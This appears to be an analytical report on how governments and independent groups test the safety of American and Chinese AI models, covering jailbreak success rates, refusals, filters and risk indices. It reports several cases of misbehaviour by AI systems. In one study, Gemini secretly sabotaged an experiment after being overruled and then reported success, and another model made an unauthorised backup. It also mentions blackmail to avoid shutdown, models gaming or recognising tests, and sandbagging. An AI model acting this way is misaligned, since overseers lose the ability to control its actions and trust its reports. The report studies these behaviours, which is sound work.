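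Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, gave the evaluation a political message, saying it showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. Even if CAISI's measurements are sound, that is a reason to ask which results the department publishes, and when.

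Groups outside the American government have since found similar weaknesses in DeepSeek's next generation of models. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past V4 Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, found that a three-year-old jailbreak worked on V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026). CAISI's finding about DeepSeek therefore looks solid, but it should not be extended to every Chinese developer. DeepSeek may also be improving. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model in October, though serious gaps remained.

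### GLM-5.2's uneven refusals

GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek's models on some of the safety tests that CAISI ran in 2026. CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 turns to build each attack. GLM-5.2 never refused. A model that refuses one task in five would still have about an 11% chance of refusing none of the ten, but the contrast with the 30 written requests is clear. GLM-5.2 probably didn't refuse because the ExploitBench tasks don't mention a malicious purpose, and security researchers do the same work to fix flaws.

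GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but far more than the American ones. None of 31 public agent-hijacking attacks succeeded against it. CAISI also used a program that keeps searching for new attacks suited to a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted this program longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

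SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's cooperation. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both beneficial and harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish one of the benchmarks.

SaferAI's result alone suggests that GLM-5.2 has no working safeguards, while CAISI's 30 requests suggest that it refuses most cyber misuse. Both results can be right because they come from different kinds of tests. SaferAI gave the model tasks to carry out, as CAISI did with ExploitBench, and the two testers agree on such tasks. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the requests.

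Claude's refusals suggest that Anthropic's safeguards block a lot of hacking and biology work, but they don't show that the safeguards block the right things, since a model that refused everything would also get a perfect score. Tests of this kind need a matching set of harmless requests to measure how much legitimate work a model refuses.

### American models under attack

UK AISI has tested the safeguards of leading companies' systems with the companies' cooperation. It found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of malicious requests, in every system it tested. The answers it obtained were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

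But some systems have become much harder to break. UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system with a publicly known method. Breaking the later one took more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak. This supports companies' claims that their safeguards have improved, at least in biology, but contradicts any claim that they can't be broken. UK AISI doesn't name the two systems, so nobody can use the comparison to check a particular company's claims.

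UK AISI saw much less progress in other areas of misuse and for some other systems. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In a public attack contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. UK AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* names the models it tests but does not publish its test questions. For two American models released in November 2026, it lists the chance that a single attack succeeds. Attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%.

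Safety scores can differ as much between American companies as between countries. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives the share of responses that stayed safe under the most effective attacks: 82% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 4% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, both American models, and 12% for Doubao 1.8, from the Chinese company ByteDance.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published results from running their own internal safety tests on the other's released models. Neither company therefore repeated a score that the other had published. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely to help with misuse. Praise from a competitor is better evidence than a company's own claim, although both companies have an interest in showing that the industry can check itself.

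### Anthropic's claim about blackmail

In 2025, researchers reported experiments in which models from several companies blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in new scenarios. Their study is only partly an outside check, because two of the five researchers work at Anthropic and the lead author did the work in an Anthropic programme. Another of the researchers works at UK AISI.

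In one scenario, an AI agent at a fictional laboratory has objected to an experiment, and its managers have overruled it. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. They then used GPT-5.5 to judge from the records whether the agent had interfered with the experiment and whether it had told the team. The table shows results for seven of the models.

| Model | Country | Secret interference | Open interference |
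|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 0 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 | China | 0 | 8 |

In the run the study describes in detail, Gemini replaced a file so that the experiment had no effect, then reported that everything had gone well. It disclosed the change only when the project leader asked directly. Kimi acted secretly only once, and less seriously, by making an unauthorised backup.

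Claude Opus 4.6 overrode the researchers in 13 of 20 runs, though always openly. These results are consistent with Anthropic's claim, which was about the original blackmail tests, but they show that progress on a well-known safety test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a new situation.

The study can't rank the models or the countries. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by trying it mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may be worse at exposing other models' weaknesses. The margins of error are also wide, because each model had only 20 runs. Gemini's 11 secret cases are compatible with a true rate from 34% to 74%, and a model with none could still have a rate as high as 16%.

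### Filters

Many companies' services include filters that block harmful requests and answers. In a hypothetical example, a model complies with 40% of harmful requests, and a filter blocks nine out of ten of the resulting answers. Only 4% of the harmful requests then get a harmful answer through the company's service, but the same model, downloaded and run without the filter, still complies with 40%.

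When CAISI compared the safeguards of GLM-5.2 and American models, it left the American companies' filters on, as customers would find them, and ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without any filters. It warns that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results. The setup is realistic for someone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machines, but it can't show whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully than the American companies trained theirs. Testing American open-weight models in the same way would help separate the effect of open weights from the effect of the developer's country.

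In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The assessment doesn't compare these safeguards with American ones, because UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American companies' filters.

Refusal rates also understate the risk from open weights. UK AISI explains that people can cheaply retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing, and that its developer can't repair a weakness in copies that others already have. CAISI therefore treats its results for open models as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse them. But testers can repeat an attack on the same weights later, whereas a company can change the filters on its service without telling anyone.

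### Graders and attackers

GPQA has an answer key, but scoring a model's reply to a harmful request requires judging whether the reply counts as help. CAISI uses other language models as graders and counts the replies that comply fully. It also counts the relevant keywords in each reply. The two measures can disagree because jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed, so a reply could count as a successful jailbreak but be less useful to an attacker than an ordinary answer.

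CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, so a confident but wrong answer counts against the model as much as a correct one. UK AISI's standard for a universal jailbreak is stricter because it requires answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model. If two graders disagree about three replies in a set of 30 requests like CAISI's, their scores will differ by 10 points.

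Scores depend even more on how hard the attackers try. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Gray Swan held a public contest in November 2026 in which people tried to break 24 models. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from the American company NVIDIA, was the easiest, with 11.4% succeeding.

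| Attempts | GPT-6.1 Terra | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 3% | 70% |
| 100 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Both models look fairly safe after one attempt, but neither does after a thousand. A company could report the first row and an outside tester could report the last, and both reports would be true.

Real attempts don't all have the same chance of success, however. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If the formula applied and everyone had sent the average number, almost everyone would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 participants (26%) did. Some probably gave up early, and some were much better attackers than others. A break rate therefore depends as much on the attackers as on the model, and a tester who hires better attackers will get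 a worse score for the same safeguards.

Public attacks, like public test questions, become less useful as tests because a developer can train a model to refuse known jailbreaks without making it resistant to new ones. That GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 public hijacking attacks is therefore weaker evidence than its results against attacks CAISI developed for it. New attacks can also break safeguards that held when the company tested them, so a later failure doesn't mean the original score was dishonest.

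### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and usually measure it by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks that a situation looks fictional or artificial.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports on a Neo Research study that used a version of an Anthropic test. The test puts models in fictional situations that threaten their goals or continued operation. Neo Research found that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The Next Web reports evaluation awareness rates of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM-5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at nearly 80%.

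A model could look safer than it is if it recognises when it is being tested. Suppose two models would each misbehave in 20% of real situations, but behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If one recognises 60% of the tests, it will misbehave in 8% of them (0.4 × 20%). If the other recognises only 17%, it will misbehave in about 17% of them (0.83 × 20%). The first model would seem about twice as safe, although the two are equally dangerous in real use.

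A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better because of it. The Next Web interprets Kimi's 60% as cases where the model recognised the test and adjusted its answers. Chow describes evaluation awareness only as the ability to recognise a test. That reading is safer, because a model's remark that a scenario looks fictional doesn't show that it would otherwise have acted differently.

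Lynch and colleagues provide limited evidence on whether suspecting a test makes a model more careful. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the laboratory scenario might be a test. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so the rate was slightly higher when it had written down a suspicion. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance, and Gemini may also have recognised the test in some runs without writing it down.

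The study also shows how much recognition depends on the scenario. In the laboratory scenario, Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 each voiced suspicion in at most 2 of 20 runs, although Neo Research had found rates of nearly 80% for Claude and 60% for Kimi. One possible reason is that newer models' training data included descriptions of Anthropic's well-known original test, which would be a form of contamination. The laboratory scenario was new and may also have been more realistic.

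Models can show similar signs in ordinary capability tests. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* examined 2,544 runs by Kimi K3 and found that the model referred to the test setup in about 61% of them, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. For example, K3 tried to work out what a grader would accept, sometimes when there was no grader. These results suggest that Moonshot trained K3 heavily on automatically graded tasks, but they don't show that K3 hides unsafe behaviour.

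A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has found that models can sandbag when told to, but it has not seen a model do so unprompted in its tests. It has tried to detect sandbagging by reading models' written reasoning and by using probes, which are programs trained to spot signs of it in a model's internal activity. Both methods became less accurate on a complex task with a larger model. Probes require access to a model's weights, so outsiders can use them on most leading Chinese models, whose weights are public, but would need the developer's help for most leading American ones.

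## Tests by Chinese evaluators of American and Chinese models

Chinese organisations test both American and Chinese models, mostly for safety, but they rarely re-run benchmarks to check a developer's published scores. The closest example is a table of ordinary benchmark results in a Shanghai safety study. The study's scores on science questions were within 4 points of the developer's for four of the five American models compared below.

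### Who does the testing

In 2025, several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to CAISI and UK AISI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. The association did not appear to be set up to test leading models. Other organisations do that, and their ties to the state and to AI companies vary.

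The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes another research institute, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab), as state-backed. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the AI safety group of China's main AI standards body, and a CAICT official is one of the group's vice-chairs. Many researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance also work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution.

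Concordia AI calls itself an independent social enterprise. It wrote one set of risk guidelines with Shanghai AI Lab and another, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), with the developer Z.ai. Readers should know about the work with Z.ai when Concordia rates models from Z.ai or its competitors, although it doesn't make Concordia's tests wrong.

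Other Chinese groups rank models by capability. Shanghai AI Lab's OpenCompass is both a free testing program and a leaderboard. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence runs FlagEval, and SuperCLUE tests models in Chinese. Neither FlagEval nor SuperCLUE appears to have tried to reproduce an American developer's published results.

### Concordia AI's risk index

In November 2025 Concordia launched a public platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A capability score measures how well a model does tasks that could be dangerous if misused. A safety score measures qualities such as honesty and how often the model refuses harmful requests. The risk index combines the two, so a very capable model with weak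 safeguards gets the highest value.

As a made-up example, suppose such an index is the capability score multiplied by the share of safety points the model missed. A model with 80 for capability and 90 for safety has an index of 8 (80 × 0.10). A model with 50 for capability and 60 for safety has an index of 20 (50 × 0.40), so it counts as riskier even though it is less capable.

In the first report, the GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk indices in all four areas. The indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax had risen and then fallen in hacking, biology and chemistry. Two families, one from each country, had become much riskier: xAI's Grok (American) in loss of control and Tencent's Hunyuan (Chinese) in biology.

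The low indices for GPT and Claude are consistent with their results against jailbreaks. Concordia tested models against 31 jailbreak methods, with higher scores for stronger safeguards. Only 40% of models scored above 80, and 20% scored below 60. GPT and Claude were the only families that stayed above 80 throughout. Biology safeguards were weaker still. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, while 35% refused less than 20%.

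Concordia probably underestimated how well the best American models can hack. Its report covers GPT-5, but the highest score it reported on the hacking test Cybench was 40%. CAISI measured GPT-5 at 73.5% on the same test. A weaker scaffold, fewer attempts or refusals could explain much of the difference.

If a refusal counts as a failed hacking task, it lowers the risk index in two ways, by reducing the capability score and by raising the safety score. In the made-up formula, halving the first model's capability score to 40 would halve its index to 4. The lower index may fairly reflect what an ordinary customer can do with the model, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards.

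Concordia also reported that the highest risk index recorded for any model had risen within a year by 31% in hacking, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. This maximum can never fall, and a single model can raise it, so the increases don't show whether the typical model became riskier.

Two later updates in Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China (2026), seem to point in different directions. The newsletter's main finding for the first quarter of 2026 was that safeguards against misuse had improved but there had been no progress on loss of control. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Both can be true if the models' dangerous capabilities grew faster than their safeguards improved. However, Concordia had launched a second version of its platform in July, and new tests or a new formula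 could account for part of the increase. Running the old version on the new models would show how much of the increase was real.

### Shanghai AI Lab's red lines

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a study of seven kinds of risk in 18 models, of which nine were American, eight Chinese and one French. In the hacking tests, a model had to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. Other tests measured whether a model could spot mistakes in biology experiments, change people's opinions, or copy itself to another machine without supervision.

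The laboratory sorted the results into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with continued monitoring. A model that crosses the "yellow line", an early warning, enters the yellow zone and needs stronger protections and controlled release. If a model crosses the "red line", its risk is intolerable, and the developer should suspend work on the model or withdraw it from use until the risk is under control.

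| Risk | Where the models were |
|---|---|
| Hacking | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow could not be ruled out for most |
| Collusion between models | No zone given |

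No model crossed a red line, but this is only limited reassurance, partly because the laboratory left out some of the strongest models of the time. It tested OpenAI's o4-mini but not o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4, although all four were available before the study's cut-off date of July 10.

The zones also depend on judgement. A red line describes an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line describes a realistic way of reaching it. To place a model in a zone, the laboratory considers where people will use it, who might misuse it and what it can do. A benchmark mainly measures the last of these. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory said it would need to study possible threats in detail before it could say more, so the result there was closer to "not known" than to "safe".

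The laboratory put open-weight and closed models in the same zones. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should act on warning signs earlier, because they lose control of a model once they release its weights. By that standard, an open-weight model should need more evidence than a closed one to be rated green.

The hacking result is also out of date. A year later, Kimi K3 and the best American models could all sometimes complete UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The Shanghai study shows only what its 18 models could do in mid-2025.

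### The 2026 update

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the study for Shanghai AI Lab in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They tested 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five American, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7. DeepSeek, which had two models in the first study, had none in this one. They updated the tests for five of the seven risks but included no new tests for biology and chemistry, where the first study had been least certain.

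In an earlier version of PACEbench, the laboratory's own hacking benchmark, models could exploit a single flaw but did much worse on networks of several machines. None got past a real defence such as a web application firewall, according to AI Safety in China. Liu and colleagues made the benchmark harder and added 17 scenarios, for a total of 32. They also ran Cybench, where models solved many easy and medium tasks but failed those that needed long planning. When models solved a task, they usually did so on the first try, and they seldom recovered from errors.

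The update includes training experiments as well as tests of finished models. When 1% to 5% of the training data was flawed, models became dishonest in unrelated areas too. In another experiment, training models to resist persuasion reduced shifts in their opinions by up to 62%.

The overview table in the update lists the risks again but no longer gives zones, so it doesn't show whether the newer models had moved from green to yellow. Liu and colleagues also don't summarise the results by country. Five American and eight Chinese models of very different sizes would be a poor basis for comparing the two countries anyway. Google's Gemma 3, for example, has 27 billion parameters, while Kimi K2 has about 1,000 billion.

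### ForesightSafety Bench

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance ranked 22 models in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark divides AI safety into 94 narrow topics, grouped under 20 broader ones. The topics range from privacy and hate speech to robots, scientific research and loss of control. The institute tested the models first with plain requests and then with five kinds of jailbreak.

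Claude models did best overall. DeepSeek and GPT models were level with them or close behind, while Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama were less reliable against jailbreaks. Llama seemed safe when requests were plain, but jailbreaks multiplied its rate of harmful answers several times, and in some cases far more. Jailbreaks sometimes lowered Claude's rate, perhaps because an obvious jailbreak makes a harmful request easier to recognise.

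DeepSeek's high ranking is surprising, given how easily CAISI jailbroke an earlier DeepSeek model. The choice of topics may explain much of the difference between the two results. A model that does well on privacy, hate speech and advice about work can rank high overall and still give dangerous answers about hacking. Rankings also don't show how far apart models are. Three models with harmful-answer rates of 1%, 2% and 30% would rank in the same order as three with rates of 1%, 2% and 3%.

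The comparison between two DeepSeek models is more informative. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning, was less safe than the ordinary V3.2 on several measures. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that training for better reasoning can weaken the effects of safety training. One pair of models can't establish a general rule, but these two are similar enough that the extra tuning is a likely cause of the difference.

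Tong and colleagues have released the benchmark, which lets outsiders repeat the tests, at least on the downloadable models, but also lets developers train on it.

### CAICT's certificates

CAICT has run an AI safety benchmark since April 2024, and its scheme resembles product certification. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, Chinese companies register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises results. The 2026 categories include coding models, AI smartphones, platforms for building models and automated tests of agents.

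A company that expects a bad result can choose not to register, so the certified models may be safer than the average Chinese model. The scheme also gives no information about American models.

CAICT can test downloadable models without waiting for a company to register. In July 2025 it released ratings for 15 open coding models, including nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced jailbreaks, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

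These results are unflattering to Chinese companies, so CAICT, a Chinese government think tank, evidently doesn't publish only good news. But ChinAI notes that most of the results are anonymous. A buyer can't tell which two models were high-risk, and an outside tester can't check a particular model's rating even though the weights are public. CAICT also reported that harmful output from one unnamed Chinese model rose by 200% under attack, which could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

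CAICT's publications have also varied from year to year. Its first framework included questions about whether a model seeks power or is hostile to people. In the first quarter of 2025, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, it reported only on hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). All 15 models in that test hallucinated more than 10% of the time.

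In February 2026 CAICT widened the benchmark to cover deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse and agents. According to AI Safety in China, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these areas. The first results were for agents that run on a user's own device. These agents produced little harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks.

CAICT points out that foreign testers concentrate on extreme risks and malicious intent, while Chinese testers look more at whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values. In a joint test with the Chinese company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on "sensitive" categories. An American tester might not count the same text as harmful. A CAICT certificate and a good result from CAISI would therefore mean different things, even if both bodies tested perfectly.

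### American scores in a Shanghai table

Before testing 18 models for risks, Shanghai AI Lab measured their general ability on 12 ordinary benchmarks. It used OpenCompass with default settings for most of the benchmarks and Inspect, a free program from UK AISI, for tests of agents. It reused scores that were already on the OpenCompass leaderboard. The laboratory wanted to describe the models and did not set out to check their developers' claims.

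The scores can still be compared with those the developers published, as in the table below for the science questions in GPQA Diamond. The developers' figures come from their launch announcements, model cards and technical reports.

| Model | Country | Developer's score | Shanghai's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning** | | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | 50.5 | 50.0 | −0.5 |
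| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 68.0 | 67.7 | −0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | US | 70.0 | 72.2 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | China | 68.4 | 69.7 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | China | 54.6 | 53.5 | −1.1 |
| **With reasoning** | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 78.2 | 75.8 | −2.4 |
| o4-mini | US | 81.4 | 77.8 | −3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (May 2025 preview) | US | 82.8 | 73.2 | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | China | 68.4 | 68.2 | −0.2 |
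| DeepSeek R1-0528 | China | 81.0 | 69.7 | −11.3 |

Without reasoning, all five scores were within about 2 points of the developers' figures, which is as close as one could expect on a test of this size. With reasoning, three of the five were within 4 points. OpenAI reported o4-mini's score at high reasoning effort, so a lower setting in the independent test could explain the model's small shortfall.

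The two large gaps, one for an American model and one for a Chinese model, are too big to be due to chance. Google lets users limit how much Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons before it answers, and a low limit would reduce its score.

The Shanghai figure for DeepSeek R1-0528 is probably wrong. It is lower than the 72.6% that CAISI measured for the original R1, which R1-0528 was meant to improve on. It also exactly matches the figure for V3-0324, so someone may have copied a number into the wrong row. Cut-off answers are a less likely cause, because R1-0528 scored 86.7% on AIME 2024, where answers are long. That is only one or two problems out of 30 below the 91.4% DeepSeek had reported.

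The mathematics results are less consistent. Anthropic reported 96.2% on MATH-500 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, while the Shanghai table lists 86.0%. The table also lists Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning at 76.8%, close to the 76.6% for Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B. But on AIME 2024, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 15 of the 30 problems and Qwen2.5-7B solved 2.

Memorisation may have helped Qwen, since Wu and colleagues found that closely related models could complete many MATH-500 questions from memory. But memorisation by Qwen can't explain why both Claude models did worse than expected. The scoring program may also have missed correct answers from Claude because of how Claude wrote them, which would explain those low scores. Someone with the models' full answers could settle the question by reading the ones marked wrong.

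The table gives no sign that American developers inflated their GPQA scores more than Chinese developers did. The laboratory did not run SWE-bench Verified, so the table can't be used to check American developers' scores on long agent tasks, where the choice of scaffold matters most.

### Using American models from China

American companies restrict the use of their models in China. OpenAI began blocking API access from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its own ban to companies that are mostly Chinese-owned, wherever they operate.

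Chinese evaluators have kept testing GPT and Claude models, but the restrictions make it harder to test them well. A tester who goes through a reseller has to trust it to pass requests to the right model with the right settings. The reseller could shorten answers or ignore settings, as some hosts of open models have, and a tester can't download Claude to check. A developer can also close an account that sends many requests about weapons or hacking, even if the sender is a safety researcher.

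Chinese testers are also unlikely to get the versions with fewer safeguards that American companies gave CAISI. The hacking and biology scores they report for closed American models may therefore reflect refusals as well as ability, as Concordia's Cybench results may have.

These problems don't arise with American open-weight models, which Chinese testers can download and run themselves. The first Shanghai study included four of Meta's Llama models. The second included only one American open-weight model, Gemma 3, although OpenAI had released the much larger gpt-oss-120b months before the study's cut-off date.

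## What the record implies for test results announced by states

Governments now announce their own test results, but outsiders have checked few of them. One way to judge them is to reason from the companies' record. Outsiders have mostly reproduced developers' scores on question-and-answer tests, and differences in setup can explain most of the gaps on agent tests. If companies report their scores fairly honestly despite having products to sell, perhaps government testers, who sell nothing, do too.

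### From companies to governments

The companies' record is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI compared eight published scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test, with its own and found no significant differences. Even if those eight were a random sample, up to 31% of all published scores could be wrong, because eight checks would still find no errors about one time in 20 (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Governments have a shorter record. If outsiders checked three of a government's results and confirmed them all, up to 63% of its results could still be wrong by the same calculation. The samples also aren't random, because people check what is easy to check, mostly public tests and downloadable models.

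Government testers, like companies, have to choose a scaffold, a token budget and a version of the model, and these choices affect their scores just as much. So when a government's score differs from a company's, as happened on SWE-bench Verified, the government's isn't necessarily the true one.

Outsiders are less able to catch mistakes in test results announced by states than in scores reported by developers. ARC Prize could show that Alibaba's 41.8% didn't hold up on unpublished puzzles because it had both the puzzles and the model. LMArena could rank the public version of Llama 4 Maverick because Meta had released it. A government can test a version of a model that no other tester has, on questions that no other tester has seen, which leaves outsiders little chance of noticing a similar mistake.

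A government can also mislead with scores that are all correct. Suppose two countries' best models are equally good overall, but the lead varies at random from test to test, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one government runs 20 tests and publishes only the ten on which its country's model did best against the other, that model will seem to lead by about 4 points, and anyone who re-runs those ten tests will confirm every score. Companies pick flattering tests too, but many other groups publish results for the same models.

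### Choosing what to publish

*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cites a newspaper report that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. CAISI still published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July, and a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with UK AISI. If the order was real and these assessments were exceptions to it, the public was getting reports on Chinese models that included American ones only for comparison.

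But the government does not publish everything that makes China look bad. According to NIST, CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites reports that CAISI has since stopped publishing such results. An administration hostile to Chinese AI would presumably want people to see them. It isn't clear whether CAISI stopped running the tests or only stopped publishing the results.

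ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the agency had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director. It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry, while others expect the agency to gain influence and perhaps money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, so a lack of staff could also explain some of the missing results.

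### How far an outsider could check

State claims differ greatly in how easily anyone else could test them. The table gives one example of each kind.

| Kind of claim | Example | Who could repeat the test |
|---|---|---|
| Public test, open weights | Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench | Anyone with enough hardware |
| Public test, closed model with filters off | The leading American models averaged 76% on ExploitBench | The developers, and testers to whom they give access |
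| Unpublished test | DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench | CAISI |
| Certificate without data | CAICT's safety certificates for Chinese models | CAICT |

The first two examples are halves of the same comparison on ExploitBench, a public hacking test from Carnegie Mellon University. A Chinese laboratory could download K3 and repeat that half, but it could not repeat the American half, because the versions of the American models on sale have their safeguards switched on and might refuse the tasks. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, 78.5%, is close to the 76% average. This gives some reassurance, but OpenAI is another American organisation and its figure covers only one model.

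PortBench is CAISI's test of rewriting programs in another language. Outsiders can only judge whether the score is plausible given the results of similar tests. CAISI could make later checks possible without spoiling the test. Before testing a model, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the tasks, a short code that changes if anyone edits the files. After retiring the tasks, it could release them so that outsiders could confirm they were the originals and look for faults.

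Outsiders may not even know what to repeat when they are shown a certificate, since most of the results that CAICT publicises are anonymous. In the United States, companies can let the government examine a model's hacking abilities for up to 30 days before release under a White House framework from August 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. If an official announced that a model had passed this review, outsiders would not know what the tests were or what score counted as a pass.

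### What officials said and what the tests found

Lutnick presented the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The ranking is fair, since the best American model won on almost every benchmark, but "far behind" fits only some of the results. In the scores CAISI published that December, GPT-5 led DeepSeek V3.1 by 33.5 points on the hacking test Cybench and by 0.8 points on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

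Lutnick also concluded that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI had tested three models, all from DeepSeek, so the evaluation can't support a warning about Alibaba or Moonshot, let alone the French company Mistral.

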